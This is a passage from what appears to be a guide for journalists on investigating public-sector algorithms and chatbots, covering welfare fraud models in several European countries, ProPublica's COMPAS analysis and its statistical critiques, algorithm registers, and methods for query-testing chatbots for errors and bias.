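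Other agencies have been slow to accept the BOSCO ruling. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) describes a €25,000 grant to Civio from the Digital Freedom Fund, which pays for lawsuits over digital rights. Civio will use the money to document which authorities are defying the ruling and how they justify it, then choose two or three cases to take to court.

The Galician regional government uses an AI system to match unemployed people with job offers, and Civio asked for the model. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reports that both the government and the region's transparency commission refused. They argued that they would lose their "return on investment" if the model were published, and they cited unspecified security problems. The Supreme Court had already rejected such a security claim in the BOSCO case. The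 investment argument is newer, and the Galician high court will have to decide whether it is stronger.

The two cases also differ technically. People wrote BOSCO's rules by hand, so anyone with programming skills who had the code could compare it with the regulations line by line. Only secrecy made it opaque. Civio was right to ask for the model in the Galician case. If that system learned from past data how to match people, its source code would show very little about the matching, and Civio would need the weights as well.

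### What reporters did with Rotterdam's model

Over several years, Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom based in the Netherlands, sent information requests to welfare agencies across Europe and worked with local newsrooms on the material it received. Most agencies refused to share the core of their systems, but Rotterdam eventually handed over almost everything, including its learned model.

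About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits. From 2017 the city used a model, first built by the consulting firm Accenture, to estimate which of them were most likely to be breaking the rules. It gave each person a score between 0 and 1, and officials used the ranking to help decide whom to investigate. Investigators could ask people about their bank statements, living arrangements and relationships. The city stopped using the model in 2021, after its own auditors criticised it.

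Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED*, which published the investigation in 2023, received the list of 315 inputs, the code, the manual for the city's data scientists and evaluations of how well the model worked. They later got the trained model and also had the training data on about 12,700 people the city had investigated.

The list of inputs was newsworthy in itself, and anyone could read it. It included age, sex, command of Dutch, the length of a person's last relationship and whether they played sports. Some inputs came from caseworkers' impressions, such as how well someone could persuade others. A caseworker trying to help might have noted that a person seemed to lack confidence, and that note could affect how suspicious the person looked.

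But a list of inputs doesn't show whether each one raises or lowers the score. The model combined several hundred decision trees, too many to follow by reading, so the reporters ran it. They made up profiles of welfare recipients, fed them into the model, changed one trait at a time and recorded the new score. This is the same test a programmer could do with Ana's claim, except that the reporters could repeat it as often as they liked, without the city's permission or knowledge.

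Being a woman, being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised the score. So did money problems and difficulty finding work, which are common among people on welfare. Several of these traits often occur together, for example in a young single mother who has recently arrived in the country. The model could treat migrants differently without a field for ethnicity, because the language fields largely acted as a proxy for it.

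The method is limited because, as in a neural network, how much one trait counts depends on the others. Changing a single field can also produce combinations of traits that hardly exist, such as someone with no children but a record of childcare problems. The reporters could reduce this problem because the training data showed them what real combinations looked like, which they would have had to guess with the model alone.

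The training data also pointed to possible problems that test profiles could not have revealed. The model had learned from records of people the city had chosen to investigate, who may not have resembled welfare recipients in general. If investigators had looked harder at some groups, they would have found more violations in those groups, and the model would have learned to send investigators back to them. The records also didn't separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes on a complicated form.

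### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these problems and tried to avoid them. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out new welfare applications that needed a closer look. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* followed the project with the city's cooperation and published their account in 2025.

The developers did much of what critics of Rotterdam had asked for. They used only 15 inputs, including a person's assets and earlier applications for benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality. They chose a type of model that people can read, related to the one that exposed the odd scores for asthma patients. They also consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

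When the city tested the first version on old cases, the model still wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, even though nationality wasn't an input. Other facts about an application can stand in for nationality, and the model learned from roughly 3,400 past investigations that reflected the choices of earlier caseworkers.

The developers of Amsterdam's model corrected this by reweighting the training data. They counted some past cases more heavily than others so that having a migrant background was no longer associated with being flagged. After they retrained the model, the gap between the groups nearly disappeared in the tests.

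In 2023 Amsterdam tested Smart Check on real applications for about three months. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals more often than people of other nationalities, and women more often than men. The city had hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real problems, but the model flagged more applicants than expected and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city dropped the project after spending about half a million euros.

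The pilot shows that a fairness test on old cases may not hold for the next group of applicants. It does not show that reweighting always fails or that it caused the new bias, because the pilot was short and a gap between groups can change a lot over a few months by chance. A reporter who had received the code, the weights and the test results in early 2023 would have had good reason to write that the model was fair. Only the records of the pilot showed otherwise, and the public knows about them because the city was willing to share a failure.

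### Outcomes in Sweden, code in France

In Sweden, reporters had nearly the opposite of what Lighthouse Reports got in Rotterdam. The Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning model to select people for fraud checks, and refused to release the model's code or even a list of its inputs. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* instead obtained records from an inspectorate that had reviewed the agency's work. The records covered about 6,000 parents whom the agency had investigated in 2017 after they claimed a benefit for staying home with a sick child.

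The records were valuable because the agency had picked about a thousand of these people at random. The random group showed roughly how often claimants of each kind really made errors, so the reporters could compare it with the people the model had picked. In the investigation, published in 2024, they found that the model disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree. Many of those it picked had done nothing wrong. (How to do this arithmetic, and which definition of fairness to use, is a subject of its own.)

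This is evidence about real people, which invented profiles can't provide. But the reporters could not tell whether the model used sex or country of birth directly or used something related to them, such as occupation. They also could not tell whether a version from after 2017 behaved the same way.

The French family benefits agency, CNAF, scores roughly 13 million households for the risk of incorrect payments. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the source code of two older versions of the scoring system through information requests, and *Le Monde* and Lighthouse Reports published an investigation of the system in 2023. The agency kept the current version secret, arguing that fraudsters could use it.

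Source code usually reveals little about a learned model, but CNAF's model was a weighted sum, and the code included the weights. Anyone could therefore see that having a low income, receiving the minimum-income benefit, or combining a disability allowance with a job raised a household's score. Readers could also calculate an invented family's score by hand. The agency could hardly claim that the pattern was an unnoticed statistical accident, since its own staff could read the same weights.

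The French code showed which circumstances counted against people, while the Swedish records showed which people were harmed. Neither could fully replace the other. The code alone, for example, couldn't show how many innocent families the agency had investigated. Most newsrooms that can ask for only one are probably better off asking for records like the Swedish ones. These can be analysed with ordinary statistics, whatever the type of model, and can support a story about harm, although agencies may refuse to release them on privacy grounds unless they can remove the names.

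### What to ask for besides the code

The code of a welfare system often leaves out the threshold for investigation, the number that matters most to claimants. A model may give Ana a score of 0.62, but somebody has to decide whether to investigate everyone above 0.6 or only the hundred people with the highest scores. That choice often depends on how many investigators the office has. It may be recorded in a spreadsheet or an email, and officials can change it without changing the model. If the office doubles its staff, Ana may be investigated even though her score is the same.

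Reading the code also doesn't reveal errors in the data the system receives. BOSCO could apply the law correctly and still refuse someone because a tax record was out of date. To find such errors, a reporter needs actual cases and the records used to decide them.

A system's effect also depends on what staff do with its results. A caseworker may treat a high score as one hint among many, or as an instruction. When Spanish prisons consider temporary leave for prisoners, they use a table of risk factors that nobody has updated since 1993. The table is simple enough that the newsroom Civio could turn it into an online simulator, but to learn how it affected decisions, Civio also analysed 250 court rulings. Sometimes the obstacle is outside the software. Civio's co-founder David Cabo programmed a robot to call the helpline for Spain's minimum-income benefit every half hour, and for 17 days nobody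 answered.

An information request for "the algorithm" is therefore likely to miss much of this, and it gives an agency an easy reason to refuse everything. Listing the items separately is better: the specification, the inputs, the test results, the threshold and who set it, the instructions to staff, and counts of who was flagged and what investigators found. The request can also list the code and the trained model. If the agency refuses those, as Spain's did in 2019, the rest may still be enough to find errors.

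### Can reporters rely on public registers?

All of this assumes that a reporter knows the system exists. Public registers of algorithms are supposed to make that information available. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first well-known ones in 2020, and several national governments have followed. An entry typically gives the system's name and purpose, the office responsible for it, the kinds of data it uses and the role of human staff. It normally doesn't include the code, weights or records of decisions.

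The British government published a standard for such entries in 2021 and made them compulsory for central departments in 2024. Compliance was poor at first. Late that year, the official register had nine entries, while the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had identified 55 automated tools in the public sector, largely through information requests. A parliamentary committee counted 33 entries in January 2025 and considered that far too few.

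Some of the most important systems were missing from the register. One was a machine-learning system that the Department for Work and Pensions used to look for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main British welfare benefit. In 2024 the Public Law Project obtained an internal analysis, which had found that the system treated people differently by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The released version didn't show which ages or nationalities fared worse, but it was far more informative than a register entry from the same department would have been.

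The Netherlands has a much larger register, open since the end of 2022, with hundreds of entries from ministries, cities and other public bodies. It was far from complete in October 2024, when the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems, only about 5 percent of which were in the register. Many entries describe simple rule-based programs, which are worth listing but easier to examine by other means.

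The Court of Audit could calculate this percentage because it had the authority to ask every organisation what it used. A reporter who searches the register and finds nothing can't tell whether an agency has no such system or hasn't listed it. An entry can still save months, because it gives the reporter the system's official name, the vendor and sometimes a reference to a risk assessment. These details make it harder for an agency to reply that it doesn't understand the request.

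Spain has no compulsory national register, and Civio is campaigning for one. The Dutch figures suggest that if Spain passed such a law, someone would need to check the register against what agencies buy and run. In the meantime, procurement records are a practical substitute, because an agency still has to pay for a system it forgets to register.

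## Can a system be judged from the record of its decisions?

Reporters who can't get a system's code or model may still be able to get a list of its decisions. If they can also find out what happened to each person afterwards, they can compare the predictions with the outcomes, a method called outcome analysis. The best-known example is ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, the secret risk score that judges in Wisconsin may consider under the *Loomis* ruling. ProPublica published its data, which allowed researchers to argue about the results in detail for years.

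### How ProPublica built the record

US courts were using many risk scores with little outside checking. In 2013 Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 of them and found that most had been examined in only one or two US studies, often by the score's own developers. Desmarais told ProPublica that she couldn't find any substantial set of US studies on whether the scores were racially biased.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the newsroom did its own. The reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because it was large, used COMPAS when deciding whom to release before trial, and was in a state with strong open-records laws. A records request got them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. (Such requests don't always go so smoothly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had to sue the US government for records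 on Medicare's use of AI to approve treatments, as Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, describe.)

The reporters kept only the 11,757 people whom the county had scored before trial. To learn what these people did next, they downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the court clerk's website, added jail and prison records, and matched the records to people by name and date of birth. Misspelled names and wrong birth dates produced some false matches. The reporters found errors in 3.75 percent of a random sample of 400 cases.

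They also had to decide what counted as reoffending. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, said in its guide that the score predicts a new offence within two years, so the reporters counted new arrests within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. Using the company's own definition was a good decision because it made it hard for Northpointe to object that they had tested the score on something it wasn't for.

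COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. The reporters treated 5 and above, which Northpointe labels "medium" or "high", as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They then sorted 7,214 people by prediction and outcome. These are the counts for Black and white defendants:

| | Black, low score | Black, higher score | White, low score | White, higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
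| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

The main finding is that COMPAS erred more often against Black defendants and in favour of white ones, and anyone with a calculator can get it from this table. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a higher score, a false positive rate of 45 percent. For white defendants, it was 349 of 1,488, or 23 percent. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders who had a low score, was 28 percent for Black defendants and 48 percent for white ones.

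The reporters also ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after allowing for age, sex, earlier crimes and actual reoffending.

### The company's reply

Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its formula the day before publication but kept the calculations secret. It later responded by analyzing ProPublica's own data to find what share of the people with a higher score went on to reoffend. This share, which statisticians call the positive predictive value (PPV), was 63 percent for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59 percent for white defendants (505 of 854). A judge could therefore take a higher score to mean about the same thing whatever the defendant's race.

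Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended COMPAS in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They found that a given score corresponded to a similar likelihood of reoffending in both groups, and blamed ProPublica's conclusion on faulty statistics.

Nobody disputed the counts, and ProPublica had itself reported the 63 and 59 percent. Both sides used the same 805 Black defendants who had a higher score and no new arrest. ProPublica divided that number by all Black defendants with no new arrest, and Northpointe divided it by all Black defendants with a higher score. ProPublica's figure matters to a defendant who knows he won't reoffend, and Northpointe's matters to a judge who has only the score to go on.

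### Why both sides could be right

It would be natural to ask for a score that is equal on both measures. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why this is usually impossible, with a formula that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- **FPR** is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the score wrongly flags.
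- **p** is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- **PPV** is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- **FNR** is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and half of group A and 30 percent of group B reoffend. In both groups, 60 percent of the people the score flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and the score misses 40 percent of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.4).

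| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60 percent of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged (two for every three reoffenders flagged) | 200 | 120 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 700 = 17% |

The formula gives the same answers: 1 × ⅔ × 0.6 = 0.40 for group A, and 3/7 × ⅔ × 0.6 = 0.17 for group B. Group B has fewer reoffenders to catch, so the score flags fewer people, and the mistakes are spread across more non-reoffenders.

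A designer can shift the unfairness from one measure to another. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 17 percent while keeping the PPV at 0.6 would mean missing 74 percent of group A's reoffenders, compared with 40 percent of group B's. The designer could instead give both groups the same error rates, with 17 percent false positives and 40 percent false negatives, but then 78 percent of flagged people in group A would reoffend, compared with only 60 percent in group B. Judges would then have good reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the group.

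In ProPublica's data the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white ones, so a score with the same PPV for both groups had to differ between them in at least one error rate. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that give probabilities. They required that a given score mean the same thing in each group, that reoffenders in both groups get the same average score, and that non-reoffenders in both groups do too. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. The proof also applies to human predictions, so going back to judges alone would not remove the conflict.

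So the gap in false positives doesn't prove that anyone built race into COMPAS, but it may still be unacceptable. The formula doesn't determine the gap's size, and a more accurate score could have lower false positive rates in both groups.

### Who pays for the mistakes

Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and works out how a gap in error rates can affect people. If a court added twelve months to the sentence of everyone with a medium or high score, then by ProPublica's figures 45 percent of Black defendants who would not have reoffended would get the extra year, against 23 percent of white ones. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants. If a high score led to a place on a training programme instead, the same gap might do no harm. A reporter therefore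 has to find out what officials do with a score before deciding which error matters most.

Both sides' measures also depend on ProPublica's records, which show arrests rather than crimes. Suppose 400 people in each of two groups of 1,000 commit new offences, and the police arrest 300 of them in one group and 200 in the other. The recorded base rates will be 30 and 20 percent, although the groups offended at the same rate. A score could then have the same PPV in both groups and still exaggerate the danger from the group that the police watch more closely. ProPublica quoted researchers who had raised this possibility about another risk score in 2013, but its data could not show how large the effect was in Broward County.

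### A mistake in the data

Three years later the economist Matias Barenstein found an error that both sides had missed. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) explains that the criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so the reporters could follow a person for two full years only if the county had scored them by 1 April 2014. ProPublica correctly dropped people scored after that date who hadn't reoffended, since they still might within two years, but it kept 998 people scored after that date who had reoffended.

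| | ProPublica's data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, Black / white | 51% / 39% | 43% / 30% |
| False positive rate, Black / white | 45% / 23% | 45% / 23% |
| False negative rate, Black / white | 28% / 48% | 28% / 49% |
| PPV, Black / white | 63% / 59% | 55% / 49% |

ProPublica's headline comparison still held. The false positive rates didn't change because they depend only on people who didn't reoffend, and all of the extra people had reoffended. The false negative rates hardly changed because the extra people had scores much like those of other reoffenders.

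The PPV was lower than ProPublica's data had shown. Among all defendants with a higher score, 48 percent had no new arrest within two years, rather than 39 percent. The reporters' mistake had made COMPAS look better than it was on this measure. Northpointe used the same faulty data in its own defence, and so did Flores and colleagues.

Barenstein found the problem without advanced statistics. He plotted the number of people in the file by the date of their score, separately for those who had reoffended and those who hadn't. Everyone in the file who was scored after 1 April 2014 had reoffended.

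### What age does to the regression

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula from its scores. Northpointe's guide gave an equation in which each year of age lowers the score by a fixed amount. If this is right, plotting score against age for people with nothing else raising their scores should give a straight line. In their plot the line bent, with each extra year lowering the underlying score by about 0.056 up to age 33, 0.033 up to about 50, and 0.021 after that.

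ProPublica's regression may have mistaken some of the effect of age for an effect of race. It sorted people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so it treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. Black defendants were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants. When Rudin and colleagues removed their estimate of the age effect and tried to predict what remained of the score, including race hardly improved the predictions. With one method, it reduced the typical error only from 0.521 to 0.506.

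Rudin, Wang and Coker concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known, but admitted that they couldn't verify this. They had no questionnaire answers about work, education or drug use, which feed into the score and which they thought were closely related to race. Northpointe replied that the guide contained a "clearly informal description". In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), they pointed out that the description was an equation, and took Northpointe's answer as a sign that the company had indeed transformed age in some unpublished way.

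Rudin and colleagues also tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. Although the rule uses only age, its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. The gap for COMPAS was about 21 points. They argue that ProPublica's error rates are therefore no better as evidence of bias than its regression. This seems right if "bias" means that the formula uses race or a stand-in for it. But however the formula works, the error rates still correctly describe which people got higher scores among those who were not arrested again.

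The 45 percent figure from the regression is therefore doubtful. The gap in false positives still holds, as does Northpointe's point that higher scores meant roughly the same thing for both groups.

### Two rules, one record

Even a perfect record shows what a system did without showing why. Suppose Ana's benefits office releases the following record of 100 claims:

| Claimants | Under 25 | Moved in the past year | Flagged |
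|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 70 | No | No | No |

The office may have flagged everyone who had moved, or everyone under 25. Both rules produce this record, and a thousand more claims of the same two kinds wouldn't show which one the office used. If the law forbids the office to discriminate by age, the answer could decide a court case. The reporter could find out with a single query, by entering an invented 40-year-old who has just moved and seeing whether the system flags her.

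Real data would probably include a few older people who had moved. A regression can use them to separate the two rules, but the answer then depends on those few unusual cases and on assumptions about the effect of age, which ProPublica got wrong.

The same gap in knowledge makes individual errors hard to prove. Rudin and colleagues found a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges who had the lowest possible COMPAS score for violence. They suspected that somebody had mistyped or left out part of his record, but could not rule out other explanations. Glenn Rodríguez found a mistake on his COMPAS form after he was denied parole. He couldn't get the decision changed because he had no way to show that the mistake had affected his score.

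### What would have happened otherwise

A record of decisions shows what happened, but not what would have happened if the decisions had been different. If a judge jails a man because of a high risk score and he later loses his job and steals, the score counts as correct, even though jail may have contributed to the theft. The record also doesn't show whether the judge would have released him without the score.

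A score can have little effect even when decisions seem to follow it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match the score. When a decision did match the score, the caseworkers had often reached it independently, which a table of scores and decisions would not show.

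Researchers can do better if they have records from before and after a system was introduced. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) studied the introduction of a risk score that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. They found that the score reduced the differences between Black and white children in investigations and in removals from home. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, so a replication by outsiders would be welcome. But the study rightly compares the score with the decisions people made without it, rather than with an ideal of equal treatment.

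Some people and outcomes are missing from the record. A bank doesn't learn whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan, and a welfare office doesn't learn about errors in claims it never checked, which is why the random checks in Sweden were valuable. ProPublica's file was also incomplete. The reporters removed 719 people because they could find no case information for them, and Barenstein noticed that another 756, the last ones by identification number, were missing for no apparent reason. People who had spent long periods in jail could also be left out, because the reporters included people who hadn't reoffended only if they had spent two years at liberty.

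### Drivers who brought their own records

When a system's owner won't release its records, the people it makes decisions about can sometimes compile their own. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with drivers and union organisers to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK. The trips date from 2016 to 2024, so they cover the periods before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023, in which an algorithm sets the fare and the driver's pay for each trip.

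After the change, pay fell and became less predictable, drivers waited longer for jobs, and inequality between drivers grew. Tech Xplore's *New research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* reports that hourly income before costs fell from over £22 to just over £19 after adjusting for inflation, and that Uber's share of fares rose from around 25 to 29 percent.

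The finding about Uber's share is more secure than the one about hourly income. Uber's share can be calculated from what the passenger paid and what the driver received, so a record of both is enough to show that it rose. Hourly income also depends on how many other drivers are working and how many people want a ride, and either could have changed in 2023 for other reasons. The drivers were also not a random sample. In the US, Kala (2025) has assembled records of about 2 million trips by 647 Uber drivers in a similar way to test whether the company pays drivers differently for similar work.

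Police records are a simpler case, though the main difficulty is again choosing what to divide by. Flock sells cameras that read number plates and alert the police to wanted cars. The company says the cameras read over 96 percent of characters correctly in optimal conditions. *In one California town, Flock misread license plates* (Mark, 2026) measures errors as a share of alerts instead, and reports that the cameras misread the plate in 71 percent of 1,427 alerts in Roseville, California, from 2023 and 2024.

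Both figures can be true. At 96 percent per character, a camera would get all seven characters of a plate right about three times in four. Suppose 100,000 cars drive past and 20 are stolen. The camera reads 15 of the stolen plates correctly and misreads about 25,000 plates overall. If just 37 of those misreadings match a plate on the police list, then 37 of the 52 alerts, or 71 percent, are wrong. An officer can use past alerts to judge how far to trust the next one, but not to work out how many stolen cars the cameras missed.

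### Where reporters needed help

ProPublica's reporters did the hardest parts of the work without Northpointe's help. They thought to ask for the scores, found a county that would release them, linked them to court records and checked the links by hand. Calculating the finding that lasted took only four counts for each group and a division. A newsroom where no one could code would have struggled to match 80,000 records, but it could have understood and checked the result.

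A statistician would have been most useful before publication. One used to follow-up studies would probably have asked who was still in the file after April 2014, and would have tried the regression with finer age bands. They could also have warned that equal positive predictive value and equal error rates tend to conflict, though the proofs that made this widely known came out only after the story.

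In a US job discrimination case of this kind, showing a gap in outcomes is only the first of three steps, according to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025). The employer can then show that the system serves a genuine business need, and the claimant must answer by proving that a less discriminatory system would have met that need about as well. In principle, that could mean training a rival model. Cen and colleagues propose instead estimating what a fairer model could achieve, using as few as seven small models and a sample of the training data. They have tried this only on artificial data, and a claimant would need an expert to do it.

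Reporters who can't afford a statistician can still publish their data and let others look for mistakes. Rudin and colleagues say they could find the flaws in ProPublica's analysis only because the data and code were public. They could not check some of the studies that Northpointe cites in support of COMPAS, because the formulas or the data behind them are secret.

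## What can be found out by questioning a chatbot?

ProPublica could analyse COMPAS because a county had kept the scores and a court had kept the arrest records. For a chatbot, usually only the company has such a record, but outsiders can make their own with a query test, which means asking questions and saving the answers. A query test doesn't require the owner's cooperation (although terms of service may forbid some versions) and often requires no code, so it is the method most open to non-experts.

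Suppose Ana's benefits office puts a chatbot on its website, and a reporter hears that it gives worse advice to people who write in broken English. The reporter collects 40 real questions from claimants and has a welfare lawyer write down the correct answers. She prepares two versions of each question, one in fluent English and one with typical learners' mistakes, and changes nothing else. She asks each version several times, each time in a new conversation, and saves the full answer with the date. Someone who doesn't know which version produced which answer then marks them all against the lawyer's list. If the broken English gets far more wrong answers, the language is the likely cause, because nothing else differed.

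### What one screenshot proves

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. The following March, two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, asked it whether businesses could take workers' tips or refuse cash. It answered that they could, although both are illegal. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), it also answered that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Because the city had promised "trusted information", these answers were newsworthy even though the reporters didn't know how often the chatbot gave such answers.

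A single bad answer proves that a chatbot can produce it, but not how often it does. If 10,000 people ask a question that the chatbot gets wrong once in 10,000 times on average, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them will get a wrong answer and be able to post a screenshot of it. A screenshot of a good answer is equally weak evidence that the chatbot works.

A tenants' lawyer posted a screenshot in which the chatbot answered that New Yorkers can't withhold rent when a landlord fails to make repairs. Reporters at The Markup asked the same question twice in the same words, and both answers were very different from the one in his screenshot.

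Repeating a question gives a rough idea of the error rate, but even a long run of correct answers doesn't rule out errors. Suppose the reporter puts 300 questions to the benefits chatbot and every answer is correct. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so at the usual 95 percent confidence level she can't rule out an error rate of about 1 percent. When no errors turn up, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this limit. A chatbot that answers 5,000 questions a day could still be getting about 50 of them wrong. The calculation also assumes independent trials, and asking one question 300 times shows only how the chatbot handles that question.

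Mayor Eric Adams responded to the New York story by keeping the chatbot online and promising to fix it. The city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. The city later improved some answers and limited which questions the chatbot would take. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

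### Telling a difference from chance

Comparing two groups takes more queries than most people expect. Suppose the benefits chatbot is wrong 10 percent of the time in fluent English and 15 percent in broken English. With 100 queries of each kind, the reporter would expect 10 and 15 wrong answers. But if the language made no difference at all, chance would still produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. A standard formula gives the number of queries she needs in each group:

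n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 sets the "5 percent level", meaning that the test will produce a false positive 5 percent of the time when there is no real difference. The 0.84 sets the "power", the chance of detecting a real gap of this size, at 80 percent. The result is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 queries per group. For her 40 questions, that means asking each version 17 times, though more questions with fewer repeats would be better. To tell 10 percent from 12.5 percent, she would need about 2,500 queries per group.

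In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported a test for discrimination by name. Fictitious résumés they sent to employers got 50 percent more replies with white-sounding names than with Black-sounding ones. Bloomberg's reporters adapted the method to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. *Analyzing OpenAI's GPT for Racial and Gender Bias* (2024) describes how they had the model rank eight nearly identical résumés at a time for four jobs, under names typical of different groups. They did this thousands of times with hundreds of names.

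If names made no difference, each of the eight résumés would come first in about 12.5 percent of the 1,000 rankings, with chance moving that figure by only about two points either way. Résumés with names distinctive to Black Americans were the least likely to come first for a financial analyst job, according to The Business of Fashion. FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024) quotes Bloomberg's conclusion that the differences would fail benchmarks for job discrimination. A common US benchmark is that no group's success rate should fall below four-fifths of the best group's. If the best group came first 15 percent of the time, any group below 12 percent would fail.

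Bloomberg's result no longer describes current models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name, asking whether to arrange a phone interview with each candidate. GPT-3.5 gave both candidates the same answer in 94 percent of the pairs. In the rest, it chose the white-sounding name 953 times and the Black-sounding name 443 times. The difference is 2.12 percent of all pairs, slightly more than the gap in a large field experiment with human recruiters. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding ones, by 0.4 to 3 percentage points. OpenAI's newest model in the test, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

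However, an average can hide opposite effects. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarises a 2025 experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, which found that five models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues' racial comparison pools men and women, so a penalty for Black men could partly cancel out an advantage for Black women.

For *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five recent models about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. They asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings, which gave them 36 comparisons between groups. At the 5 percent level, about two of these would look significant by chance alone, so they applied a stricter standard, and none passed it. They also planted artificial biases in some of the data to test their method, which reliably found the larger ones but not the smallest,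 so small biases may remain. Names are only one clue to a person's background. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone.

The candidate listed first gained about 0.11 places in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, an effect at least as large as any they found for race. A tester who always put the same group first could easily mistake this order effect for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake when one of their checks seemed to show a gap of 0.32 points. They then noticed that the names being compared had come with different applications. On the same applications, the gap was 0.01 points.

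### Marking answers that are not simply right or wrong

A lawyer can check an answer about tips in seconds, but an answer about a war or an election may be accurate and still mislead. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC therefore asked journalists to judge the answers in their study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" The 271 journalists marked 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

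They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. The most common was sourcing, at 31 percent, which includes links that don't support the claim. Twenty percent of the answers had significant problems with accuracy, so the 45 percent figure doesn't mean that chatbots get the news wrong nearly half the time, as people often assume. In one inaccurate answer, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly with sources, while the other three chatbots ranged from 30 to 37 percent.

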